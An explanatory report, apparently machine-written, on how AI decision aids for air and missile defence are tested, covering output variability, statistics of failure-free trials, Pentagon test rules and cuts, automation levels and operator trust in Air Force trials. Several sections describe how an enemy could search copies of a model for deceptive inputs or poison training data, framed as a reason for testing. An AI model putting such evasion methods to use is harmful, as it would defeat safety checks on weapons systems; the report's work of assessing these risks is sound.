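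### Chance by design in language models

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and many services then pick the word at random according to those probabilities. This randomness helps a commander who wants several courses of action. Developers can remove it by always picking the most likely word, but they then lose the variety. They can also keep the variety and make the picks repeatable by fixing the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random sequence.

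A fixed seed makes output repeatable only if the arithmetic is repeatable too. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) shows that image generators running on graphics processors can produce different images from the same seed, because their output depends on the batch. When Xin and colleagues combined fixed seeds with their load-independent arithmetic, all 512 answers they tested on each of three models were identical under different loads, but the servers produced 8% to 16% less text than usual.

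Small variations can build up when a language model carries out a task in many steps. *ARIA* (2026) describes a system that tests car infotainment software by working through its menus. The system's developers ran six tasks five times each under identical conditions. Tasks of one to three steps gave the same result every time, while those of more than seven were less stable. Most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error, and completed runs did not contradict one another. In air defence, a run that produces no recommendation could lead to a missed threat, so an aid would need simpler software to fall back on.

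### A score on the edge

A change too small for a person to notice can move a score across the threshold for engagement. Suppose a classifier scores tracks on a particular course as follows, where v is the measured speed in metres per second:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.02 × (v − 250)))

In an invented example with an engagement threshold of 0.7, a track at 292.3 m/s scores 0.6997 and one at 292.5 m/s scores 0.7006. The aid recommends holding fire at the first and shooting at the second, although a display with two decimal places would show 0.70 for both. Any threshold can separate nearly identical tracks in this way. The written rule that labelled tracks hostile above 250 m/s would give different labels at 249.9 and 250.1 m/s. In a neural network, the point at which the recommendation changes depends on all the inputs together, and some small changes can move the score much further than the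 0.2 m/s difference does here.

Software can reduce the flipping by using two thresholds. It might recommend engagement when the score rises above 0.72 and withdraw the recommendation only when it falls below 0.68. The tiny change in speed would then not change the recommendation. But the advice would depend on the track's history, and some correct recommendations would come later. Averaging three radar measurements taken a second apart also helps, but uses two of the 18 seconds the crew had against the faster missile. A display could also mark scores close to the threshold so the crew doesn't mistake a near-tie for a firm judgement.

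### Messages in a different order

An aid consists of many programs that send one another messages, and a message that arrives slightly late can change the result. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) gives an example from ROS 2, software that links the parts of a robot. A planning program issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects detected in camera images. In one run the detection program is slightly slow, so the planner uses image 2 instead of image 3. Similarly, in an air defence aid, a friendly aircraft's transponder reply might arrive just before a recommendation in one run and just after it in the next.

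Software can produce different outputs from the same input even without machine learning. Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026), in *RSLCPP*, fed the same laser-scanner recording 100 times to a conventional program that estimates a vehicle's position. The results were identical on one processor but varied noticeably on two others. When the team forced the programs to run in a fixed order, every run on every processor gave the same result. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 repeats of one driving simulation differed even without sensor noise, partly because of timing. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) identifies another cause: start-up delays, which shift the programs' timers relative to one another.

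The remedy is to make each program read its inputs and release its outputs at fixed moments, as a car industry standard already does. In the example from Huang and colleagues, each detection reaches the next program 29 milliseconds after the detector reads the image, even if it is ready sooner. A missile flying at 850 m/s travels about 25 metres in that time, so the delay is a small drawback. In a live system, however, the delay has to be long enough for the slowest calculation, and scheduling inside the aid cannot control when a radar echo or a data-link message arrives. Sagmeister and colleagues intend their tool for simulation and debugging only.

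### Tests, investigations and neighbouring ships

A single successful test proves less when outputs vary. If an aid wrongly recommends firing at an airliner in one of every 20 runs of the same scenario, it has a 95% chance of passing a single run. The rarer the error the buyer needs to rule out, the more repeats are needed.

The test equipment may also cause different outputs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that the same simulated driving test can pass on one run and fail on the next. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found potentially inconsistent results in a third of the scenarios they ran in the driving simulator CARLA, and traced the problem to the simulator. Developers should therefore make the simulator repeatable first, then deliberately vary message timing and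 processor load, because a rig that always delivers messages in the same order would miss a fault that appears only in a different order.

After an accident, investigators may replay the recorded tracks and get a different recommendation from the one the crew saw. To prevent this, the aid needs to log:

- the exact inputs to the learned component, with their order and times of arrival;
- the versions of the model, the other software and the processor;
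- any random seed, and the batch size and settings that affect the arithmetic;
- the score before the threshold, the resulting recommendation and what the screen showed.

The last item matters most, because investigators can use it to learn what the crew saw even if the replay fails. The order of messages is easy to forget. A simulator that uses a fixed order will reproduce its own result every time, but that may not be what happened on the ship. Limited storage is a weak reason to leave these records out. In an invented example, 1,000 tracks that each produce 200 bytes of log data a second would fill about 17 gigabytes a day, though raw radar data would take far more. The logging also has to work on the day, and crews have to leave it switched on, as the missing records from Vincennes and the Gulf War Patriots show.

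Two ships can see different advice about one aircraft even if they carry the same frozen model. Their radars view it from different angles, so one score may be 0.71 and the other 0.69, which would produce different labels if the cutoff were 0.70. During an update, the ships may also be running different versions. Sending the score and version number along with the label would let each crew see why the other's advice differs, but they would still need a rule for whose label to follow. Updating every ship at once avoids mixed versions but could give the whole fleet the same new error.

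### Radar noise and human crews

Radar measurements fluctuate, and two crews given the same picture may decide differently. Commanders have always worked with both kinds of variation, so it is largely unfair to demand perfect repeatability from a learned component. Identical wording from a language model has little value in itself, and a buyer who insisted on it could get a slower aid that was no safer.

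Radars and crews also vary, but engineers can measure a radar's noise, design for its usual spread and reduce it by averaging. Training and procedures can address the reasons crews vary, and investigators can question crews afterwards. Variation in a learned component is acceptable on similar terms, if developers have measured it and know which recommendations it can change. Radar noise can also add to the learned component's variation, since noise in the track is one of the things that pushes a score over the threshold.

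A model that always gives the same output for the same input can still be unpredictable. For example, a frozen model might label a missile approaching at one unusual angle as friendly every time, on every ship. Developers would never find this error by repeating tests that didn't include that angle.

Suppose two hypothetical aids are each wrong 1% of the time. The first errs at random, in one out of 100 runs of any scenario. The second always gives the same answer to a given scenario, but is wrong in one scenario out of 100, and nobody knows which. Running the first aid three times and taking the majority answer cuts its error rate to about 0.03%, provided that the runs are independent. Doing the same with the second leaves its error rate at 1%. If an enemy discovers the bad scenario and uses it for every attack, the second aid will be wrong every time.

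## How much testing can show

Repeating one test cannot reveal errors in situations that the test leaves out. Testers therefore need many different situations, and they can calculate the smallest number that could support a claim about how often an aid fails.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose an aid fails in a fraction p of engagements. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p and n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or worse with 95% confidence, testers choose n so that an aid with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing every trial:

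(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this is −2.9957 ÷ −0.01005, or about 298.1, so testers need 299 trials. For low failure rates, the number of trials needed is close to 3 ÷ p, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Time needed at one trial a quarter |
|---|---|---|
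| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 749 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7,489 years |

In April, Collins (2026), the general who directs the US Missile Defense Agency, promised Congress test opportunities at least once a quarter. The last column is based on that schedule. One event can include several engagements, but quarterly events would each need about 75 to reach 299 within a year. A single failure raises the total number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 from 299 to 473.

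Even a low failure rate can produce several mistaken recommendations to fire over a large campaign. An aid that made one per 10,000 sorties would have made about four over the 41,000 or so coalition sorties of the 2003 Iraq campaign.

### How many live tests there have been

The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 112 attempts since 2001 to destroy a target by hitting it directly, across four weapon systems including Patriot and THAAD. Of these, 92 succeeded. Even if all 112 had succeeded, that would have ruled out only failure rates above 2.6%, or about 1 in 38. THAAD hit its target in all 16 of its attempts, which rules out only failure rates above 17%, or about 1 in 6.

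Live intercepts are still rare. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) reviews major weapon tests independently of the programmes that run them. Its report *Missile Defense System (MDS)* lists 22 test events for the 2025 fiscal year. Crews fired interceptors at real targets in only three: one from Guam, one at a NATO exercise and one with Patriot. The others were ground tests, cyber tests, simulations, tracking exercises and simulated shots. Some planned flight tests are also delayed. In the 2022 fiscal year, the Missile Defense Agency conducted six of nine planned flight tests and met its objectives in five, according to GAO.

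The aid's judgement is only a small part of what these tests measure. The intercept record counts hits on targets that the agency launched to be shot at. It does not count airliners that the software correctly left alone. Many of the failures for which it gives a cause were mechanical, such as an interceptor's kill vehicle not separating from its booster. Operator error caused two, and a bad software configuration stopped one launch. An aid could be seriously weak at telling friend from enemy without affecting this record.

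Recent combat has produced far larger raids than any test range could. Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and more than 200 that October, according to Collins. The Missile Defense Agency has analysed how its systems performed in real engagements, and DOT&E calls this work highly valuable for improving software and deciding what to test next. Developers could also test a learned component by replaying recorded raids to it, provided they had kept those recordings out of its training data.

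But combat results are hard to turn into a failure rate. NTI's *Global Missile Defense Race*, written before these raids, could not identify one unambiguous ballistic missile intercept in combat, because it is usually difficult to tell whether a shot worked. Collins says the defences continue to perform "exactly as intended", but he runs the agency that built many of them, and his statement includes no failure rate. DOT&E says it has no access to the Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine.

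### When the calculation breaks down

The formula works only if the trials are independent. Suppose testers run 3,000 simulated engagements, covering 30 scenarios with 100 small variations each. If the variations of a scenario nearly always pass or fail together, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials. Thirty successes rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 10, whereas 3,000 independent successes would rule out a rate above about 1 in 1,000. Live tests can have the same problem on a smaller scale. THAAD's 16 attempts came from 14 events. Two of the events had two targets each, and both attempts in each of those events shared a day, crew and equipment.

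Each combat condition must also appear in the trials about as often as it would in a real attack. Suppose an aid passes 2,995 trials, none of which involve jamming. If a tenth of real engagements involve jamming and the aid fails in half of those, its overall failure rate is at least 5%, or 50 times the 0.1% rate that the tests seemed to rule out.

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reports that flight tests, ground tests and detailed simulations of US missile defences have included too little variety in countermeasures, electronic attack, debris, raid sizes and engagements involving several systems. The Missile Defense Agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate a new capability. That is a reasonable engineering goal, but such tests poorly represent the range of combat conditions. DOT&E has also said since the 2021 fiscal year that adversaries develop new threats faster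 than the agency develops targets and threat models to represent them.

Changing the aid weakens the count too, since results for an old version are only indirect evidence about a retrained one.

### An opponent who chooses the inputs

The calculation treats each engagement as a random draw, but an enemy can look for situations that the aid handles badly. Average accuracy is a poor guide to performance in such situations because they may be so rare in ordinary data that they hardly affect the average.

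Suppose a model gives the wrong answer for one in 10,000 possible variations of a missile's path and radar appearance. By the same formula, testers who try 2,995 random variations have a 74% chance of finding no errors. An enemy with a good copy of the model who tries 29,956 variations on a computer has a 95% chance of finding at least one that causes an error. If the enemy then uses that variation in every attack, the failure rate in those attacks could rise from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 100%.

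Real attacks would be harder than this. The enemy needs a close enough copy of the model, the missile has to be able to fly the chosen path, and its radar returns have to be similar to those in the simulation. These obstacles are a good reason to protect the model and its training data, but testers can't easily quantify them.

Jatho and Kroll describe a similar problem with image recognition. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, had said he expected a target recognition system to beat a gunner who got 90% on flash cards. Jatho and Kroll respond that a network can learn the details of such a test too closely, and that its accuracy falls on a separate set of images from the same source, while people's accuracy does not. They also cite research suggesting that some vulnerability to deception may be unavoidable with current methods.

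Adding sensors may help, because the enemy then has to deceive several at once. But Jatho and Kroll note that each extra input gives the enemy another thing to manipulate, and that the number of possible deceptions grows faster than the number of valid inputs. They consider it an open question which effect is larger. Their article dates from 2022, but ARI's April 2026 policy paper still lists deceptive inputs and data poisoning among the ways an adversary could exploit military AI. The ARI paper is a policy argument, not a new experiment, so it is better evidence of continuing concern than of how often current models fail.

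### What the Pentagon's manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under realistic conditions. It explicitly applies to missile defence but concentrates on supervised learning, and it excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a track classifier but not a weapon-assignment program trained in simulated battles or a language model that drafts courses of action, both of which are arguably harder to test.

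The manual separates data into four sets. Developers use the first to train the model and the second to adjust its settings. They share the third with the testers so that both can measure the model in the same way. The testers keep the fourth, an independent set, to themselves. It must share no examples with the other sets, include unfamiliar situations, and allow for faulty inputs.

The independent set is the most useful protection against a model that has only learned the test, but it can become less effective with repeated use. If testers report a score after every attempt and the developer keeps adjusting the model, the developer gradually fits it to data they have never seen. Testers can limit this by reporting few details and adding new cases, and according to the manual, the set should grow over time.

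It also requires test plans to say how often a model is retrained, and contracts to address testers' access to the trained parameters and training data. It requires test organisations to define what counts as adequate, and does not set a maximum failure rate or a minimum number of trials. This is sensible for a document that covers everything from maintenance software to missile defence, but it means a buyer has to agree on those numbers for each aid.

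CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module may not correspond directly to how well the system works in operations. For example, a module can have high overall accuracy and still miss threats.

### Simulation as evidence

Testers could run 29,956 trials in simulation in a little over eight hours, at one second per engagement. But the result would apply only to the simulated world, and they would need separate evidence that the real one is similar. In a hypothetical example, an aid's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 wherever the simulator is accurate, but the simulator is wrong about 1% of real engagements. If nobody knows how the aid behaves in that 1%, testers can claim only that its overall failure rate is below 1.01%, and more simulated trials could not bring that limit below 1%.

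Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for a stated use. Engineers support that decision by comparing the simulation's output with measurements from live tests, so a shortage of live tests also weakens the simulations meant to make up for it. DOT&E recommends flying relevant intercept tests before running the simulations that count as official test results.

According to DOT&E, the Missile Defense Agency has been getting models independently accredited faster, but Patriot still has no accredited model. No one has validated the models of debris left after an intercept either. During kill assessment, a learned component trained or tested on unrealistic debris could mistake wreckage for a surviving missile.

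The agency had also been building a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile defence system, but it removed the funding in the 2024 fiscal year and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool. This is a particular problem for a battle management aid, since a simulation of one launcher cannot show whether two launchers will waste their interceptors on the same target.

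Collins says that the agency is embedding machine learning "across the kill web" (the network of sensors, command systems and weapons) to help allocate resources during large raids. He describes this as ongoing work and doesn't name a system that crews already use. Live tests are scarcest for large raids, so any evidence about these learned components would have to come mostly from simulation.

### What other methods can prove

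Testers can divide the aid's intended operating range into conditions and check that they have tried each one. Suppose six factors matter, such as speed, height and strength of jamming, and each has five settings. That gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. A well-chosen set of 25 tests can include every possible pair of settings at least once. This is an efficient way to find a fault that depends on two settings, but it can miss one that depends on three.

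Coverage of this kind doesn't give a failure rate, because the 25 tests are not a random sample of combat. Its value also depends on how far apart the test settings are. In Shaya's experiments, the accuracy of the radar image networks fell sharply when the nearest training angle was 30 degrees away, so tests spaced 60 degrees apart could miss similar errors. But everyone can see which conditions are untested, and a commander can avoid relying on the aid in them.

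In stress and fault tests, engineers introduce faults deliberately. They might disconnect a data link, switch off a friendly aircraft's transponder, rotate the radar picture, as happened with the misaligned launcher in Iran, or overload the processor. An aid that passes can cope with those faults at the levels tested, though perhaps not with two of them together. These tests are fairly cheap because they need no enemy missile, and several past accidents began with faults that engineers could stage this way. Even the rehearsal that the Missile Defense Agency held before its current ground test campaign uncovered many integration problems.

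An independent team playing the enemy can look for deceptive inputs that ordinary tests would miss. The Department of Defense manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include counter-AI techniques, such as poisoning the training data and evading the model. A successful attack proves that the aid has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, because a real enemy may have more time, more skill or a better copy of the model. Testers should report how long the team worked and what information it had about the aid. The team should also know about any defence built into the aid, since hiding it could make a weak defence look strong.

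US missile defence has not yet had enough testing of this sort even for conventional cyber-attacks. DOT&E reports that nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against such attacks in realistic conditions. Delays to other tests and unavailable equipment have repeatedly reduced the scope of these trials.

Formal proof can cover every input in a range, which no number of trials can do. In the earlier example of a classifier that scored tracks by their speed, the score always rises with speed and is about 0.6985 at 292 m/s, so no track slower than 292 m/s can reach the engagement threshold of 0.7. For a neural network, software can follow a range of inputs through the calculation and work out upper and lower limits on the score. These limits often become looser at each step, so for a large network they may be too loose to prove anything useful.

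A proof also covers only the property that engineers wrote down. The proof in the example does not show that the radar measured the speed correctly or that 292 m/s is a sensible limit. Proving that the aid never labels a missile harmless would be much more valuable, but it would require a mathematical description of every missile and how it looks on radar. Formal proof is therefore best suited to narrow rules, such as never recommending an empty launcher.

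Finally, a new aid can run beside the existing system, receiving the same live data and recording what it would have recommended without showing the crew. Using real sensors and traffic removes much of the doubt that comes with simulation. If 1,000 harmless aircraft pass each day, the aid will process 29,956 in about a month, and flight records can later confirm what most of them were. The aircraft are not fully independent, because many fly the same routes every day, so testers would want data from several regions and seasons.

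Silent running can therefore give good evidence about mistaken shots in peacetime. It gives almost no evidence about missed threats, because hardly any hostile missiles appear, and it doesn't show how crews would react to the recommendations. It can also mislead if testers assume the existing system's output is correct, so someone has to find out which system was right when the two disagree.

### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

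In May 2025, five months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to DOT&E, the office that wrote it. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The order also ended contractor support. Hegseth said the office had redundant functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still have their own test teams, but these belong to the organisations that want the weapons.

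A later article, Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), puts the staff cut at 74% and the budget cut at nearly 80%. Going from 94 people to 46 is a cut of about half, so the 74% figure must be based on a different starting point or a different group of staff.

GAO reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) and found that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The finding concerns the office's capacity and doesn't establish that a faulty weapon has reached crews as a result. GAO (2026) reported in June that DOT&E was still analysing its workforce and workload. Congress had asked for a report on how the reorganisation affected testing, but the office missed the deadline, according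 to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

GAO also asked whether Congress should formally extend the office's authority to weapons bought through a faster route called middle-tier acquisition. If developers delivered a learned component this way, the independent office might have no clear right to review its tests.

The missile defence tests of 2025 show no obvious effect from the cuts. DOT&E staff observed only three of the 14 events held before the order. They observed two of the eight held after it, though both of these were simulations. The office can also influence tests it does not attend. In December 2024 it rejected the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because it had too few resources for future flights. The agency has since received the money to replace an important test ship, which resolved one of the main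 objections.

In August 2026, Military Times reported that DOT&E had removed its annual reports from public view, despite a legal duty to publish them. An official said adversaries could use AI to build profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. A list of untested conditions could indeed help an attacker choose one, but the office already put its more sensitive missile defence findings in a separate classified report, and Congress relies on the public version when deciding what to fund. Without public reports, outsiders will also find it much harder to check whether an aid has passed its tests and what conditions those tests covered.

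## Operators who have seconds to judge a recommendation

Running a new aid silently beside the old one shows what the new aid would have recommended, but not what a crew would have done with the advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes operators more likely to accept a wrong recommendation, while mistrust makes them more likely to reject a right one. The type of mishap that follows either error depends on what the aid recommended.

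| Aid's recommendation | Operator accepts it, but it was wrong | Operator rejects it, but it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Mistaken shot | Missed threat |
| Hold fire | Missed threat | Mistaken shot |

Teaching crews to be more sceptical can also make them reject correct recommendations. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aid makes 10,000 recommendations to fire and 100 of them are wrong. A careful crew rejects 80 of the wrong ones, but also 2% of the 9,900 right ones, which is 198.

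| | Mistaken shots | Missed threats |
|---|---|---|
| Crew accepts everything | 100 | 0 |
| Crew checks | 20 | 198 |

The crew's checks more than double the number of errors, from 100 to 218. Checking is still worthwhile if a mistaken shot does more than about 2.5 times (198 ÷ 80) as much harm as a missed threat. If the two errors are equally harmful, checking helps only if the crew rejects fewer than 80 of the right recommendations, or about 0.8%. For an aid that is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, the limit falls to about 0.08%. A more accurate aid therefore leaves the crew less room to improve on it, and its errors are so rare that the crew gets little practice at spotting them.

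### A crew that does not trust the aid

In the ballistic missile scenario that Cruz and colleagues analysed, an intercontinental missile, probably with a nuclear warhead, is heading for the United States. Senior officers follow standing procedures to work out a response, and the aid generates its own from the same information. If the two responses differ, the crew has to choose between them.

The fault tree lists four ways this can lead to a successful attack. The response may come too late, use the wrong countermeasure, target the wrong object (such as a decoy released along with the warhead) or go to the wrong place. The team thinks the crew is highly likely to miss a time-sensitive decision, because it must resolve a disagreement while trying to stop a missile.

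Delay can do more damage than a poor choice. In a hypothetical case, the crew's plan has a 70% chance of working and the aid's plan has an 80% chance, but a minute of argument lowers both by 20 percentage points. Using the crew's plan immediately is then better than using the aid's plan a minute later, when its chance has fallen to 60%.

The fault tree treats mistrust as a failure, even though the scenario does not establish which plan is right and a crew would be correct to reject a bad one. Before calling mistrust a hazard, an analyst would need to know how often the crew rejects recommendations that would have worked.

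Cruz and colleagues propose a deadline for the crew's decision, regular training and a single set of procedures that both the crew and the aid follow. A deadline is a good idea, but it requires a plan for what happens when it passes. They propose that the aid then issue an updated recommendation, which would keep the advice current but give a hesitating crew something new to read. Shared procedures would reduce disagreement, but an outdated procedure would mislead both the crew and the aid, and their agreement would wrongly appear to confirm the recommendation. The team also wants the aid to consider the crew's own recommendation, which has the same drawback because the aid could repeat the crew's mistake back to it. The team based these remedies on its experience and did not test them on operators.

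Operators sometimes refuse help from a machine. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. At least one pilot switched his assistant off because he was convinced it would endanger him. It is unclear whether he was right, so the case shows only that a pilot who distrusts an aid may get no benefit from it.

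### Simulated engagements without people

An engagement takes longer when people make more of the decisions themselves. In another Naval Postgraduate School project, *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) split an engagement into 17 decisions, from accepting the first radar detection to authorising a second shot. They gave each decision a level of automation on a published ten-point scale. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 3 the software offers a few options and the operator chooses, and at level 5 it carries out its suggestion once the operator approves. At level 6 the operator has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the software acts first and then informs the operator, and at level 10 it acts alone.

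The team simulated each case 1,000 times.

| Threat | Time available | Automation | Engagements completed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 58.65 minutes | Level 1 throughout | 100% |
| Ballistic missile | 9.72 minutes | Levels chosen according to risk | 0% |
| Ballistic missile | 9.72 minutes | Six of the 17 levels raised | 100% |
| Hypersonic missile | 1.51 minutes | Level 10 throughout | 83.5% |

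The second and third rows matter most for safety. The team had rated two decisions as high-risk, checking whether friendly forces were nearby and selecting the attack, and put both at level 3 so that an operator would make them. With those settings, the missile arrived in every run before the operator had finished selecting an attack. The team then raised six decisions, including these two, to levels between 6 and 10, where the operator can at most veto an action before it happens. The defence then succeeded in every run.

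Success in the simulation only meant finishing before the threat arrived. Every engagement involved a single threat, and the team assumed that detection and a kill were certain. Automating the check for friendly forces therefore saved time with no possibility of killing a friendly pilot in the simulation. The result shows that keeping a person in charge of every risky decision can be incompatible with the time available, but it does not show that the automated version is safer.

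The team also did not time any real operators. It divided the drone's flight time by 17 to get 3.45 minutes for each manual decision, and did the same with the hypersonic missile's to get about five seconds for each automated one. Seventeen manual decisions would therefore take the drone's whole flight, but every manual run finished in under 58 minutes, so some decisions must have taken less than their allotted time. The decision to fire again was probably one of them, since the first shot never missed. The manual crew's 100% success rate therefore depends largely on the model's assumptions. Jones and colleagues recommend measuring how long people take, which would be the most useful improvement to their model.

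### What the Air Force's trials measured

The US Air Force tested planning software with operators in three runs of its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) in 2025, and in a larger trial called MASH in May 2026. The published examples mostly concern planning attacks and the support they need. That planning takes a crew many minutes, so it is a less demanding test of human judgement than responding to an incoming missile.

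The second DASH trial, in July 2025, was about choosing a weapon for an identified target. Six companies and an Air Force team watched crews work unaided, built tools in two weeks and then compared crews with and without them. Officials' figures for the gain in speed differ widely. Elodie Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. Major General Robert Claude said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, which makes the software 120 times faster for the whole set of plans. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compares the rate per plan and gets 400. Ohlund's lower figure might include the time operators spent choosing, which would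 make it the most relevant one for a crew, but this is unclear from his remark.

Accounts of the plans' quality also differ. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an official Air Force release, Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said that the machine's plans were not all completely viable. Both statements can be true if people's plans also had flaws. Claude's example of an error was a plan to use a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. A crew would quickly reject a nonsensical plan, but an operator has to know how the weapon finds its target and what the weather is like there to catch this error.

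The volume of output also makes checking harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If each solution took ten seconds to check (an illustrative figure), an operator would need 50 minutes for a single problem, about three times as long as people took to write three plans from scratch. In practice the operator looks at the top of a ranked list, so a safe choice depends heavily on the ranking. Henley mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. If that is right, fixing the software would have done more good than asking operators to find the errors.

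In the third trial, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked with seven teams' tools to plan whole sequences of action. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best tools met the same standard (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*).

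The comparison favours the machines because it sets the best tools against typical people. The release omits the average tool's result, the number of plans, who judged them and whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Its speed figures are also inconsistent, since software "up to 90%" faster than a 19-minute baseline would take at least 1.9 minutes. Ohlund adds that his team saw no hallucinations, which the release defines as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. But if 3% of even the best tools' plans failed, the software did produce incorrect outputs, so he must have meant something narrower, such as invented facts.

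Weather is the other weak point because the simulation could not fully include it. Staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand, which made the third trial a poor test of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake Claude described after the second trial.

If trained operators' own plans failed more than half the time, it is hard to be confident that the same people would catch a machine's subtle errors. Judging a plan can be easier than writing one, but the trial's published results don't include how well operators judged plans. A solicitation carried by BidNet Direct shows that the organisers of a trial on generating courses of action had meant to measure how many decision opportunities operators missed, how fast and free of error their decisions were, and how confident they felt. Henley's release gives figures only for speed and the quality of plans. For safety, the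 most useful result would be whether operators were less confident when the software was wrong.

Confidence rose. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who was sceptical at first, said that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust. Treating such a plan as a starting point is sensible when there are minutes left to finish it, but an operator with 13 seconds to approve a shot doesn't have time to do that.

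MASH linked three kinds of tool, each from a different developer. The first recommended what could be done about a target, the second ranked the means of doing it, and the third built courses of action around the best matches. An error in the first could therefore pass through the other two. If each stage were right 97% of the time (an invented figure), the chain would be right about 91% of the time, assuming that errors were independent and no later stage corrected an earlier one.

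Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that the operators also served as the expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. This helps developers improve software quickly, but it is a poor way to judge the software because the evaluators had helped to shape it. One captain said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could complete five or six with the tool. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way and described only initial trends.

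Even a perfect score in such a wargame would provide little evidence about rare mishaps. By the formula for trials without a failure, success on 20 independent problems rules out only failure rates above about 14%. Thousands of solutions to the same 20 problems add little, because they are not independent. A two-week trial also cannot show what happens after months of uneventful watches, or when an enemy has studied the software. Operators' knowledge that a wrongly approved attack in a wargame kills nobody may also affect how readily they approve one.

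### Why checks fail and what might help

Automation changes the operator's job from doing the work to supervising it. Researchers have long expected that more automation improves results while it works, but makes people more dependent on it and less able to cope when it fails. Several of the ways an operator's check of a recommendation can fail have practical remedies, though the evidence for them in air defence is limited.

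An operator cannot check a recommendation using only the information that produced it. One remedy is to give a crew member a source the aid does not use, such as civil flight plans or a direct line to the ship whose aircraft are landing. That person should start checking when the track appears, before the aid recommends a shot, so that the check is not left to the last 13 seconds. They should also record a judgement before seeing the aid's. The accidents are better evidence that crews need a second source than that this remedy works. The Vincennes crew overlooked correct readings, so someone has to be assigned to read the second source aloud. A developer could test the arrangement by feeding a false identity to the aid but not to the second source, and counting how often the crew notices.

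A display can hide uncertainty that the aid has calculated. A ranked list puts one weapon first whether it is far better than the second or practically equal, and it does not show that the choice depends on clear skies. For the infrared weapon, a short warning such as "needs clear view, cloud reported" would be more useful than a percentage, because the operator would know what to check and the warning would not depend on a calibrated score. A software rule could raise the same warning or block the option. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the absence of factors like cloud cover and expected developers to add them, but he had no result from a corrected version.

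An operator who reads four words a second needs 15 seconds to read a 60-word explanation, but has only 13 seconds left against the faster missile in the coastal radar example. Reading three fixed items, such as "no reply, descending, outside corridor", would take about two seconds, and the operator would not have to search for them if they always appeared in the same place. Longer explanations are better suited to planning before an attack and reviewing decisions afterwards.

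Explanations may not help operators to catch errors. DefenseScoop reports that the software in the second DASH trial often gave reasons for its rankings, which made battle managers more confident. That confidence is useful when the ranking is right, but a plausible reason could also make an operator more likely to accept a wrong one. A fair test would give two groups of crews the same right and wrong recommendations, with explanations for only one group, and count the wrong ones each group accepted and the right ones it rejected. If the group with explanations accepted more of both, the explanations would have persuaded crews without helping them to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

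Skill can fade when software does most of the work. The MASH captain's figures suggest that a unit that plans its day around five or six taskings an hour would manage about one if the tool failed. It might manage even less if its people had stopped practising. The obvious remedy is regular drills with the aid switched off, including some in which it fails halfway through an engagement. Commanders could also avoid committing the unit to a pace that it cannot come close to sustaining by hand. The DASH trials already timed crews without assistance, so the Air Force could repeat that measurement with the same crews after a year of using the tools. Only such a comparison would show whether the drills had preserved the skill.

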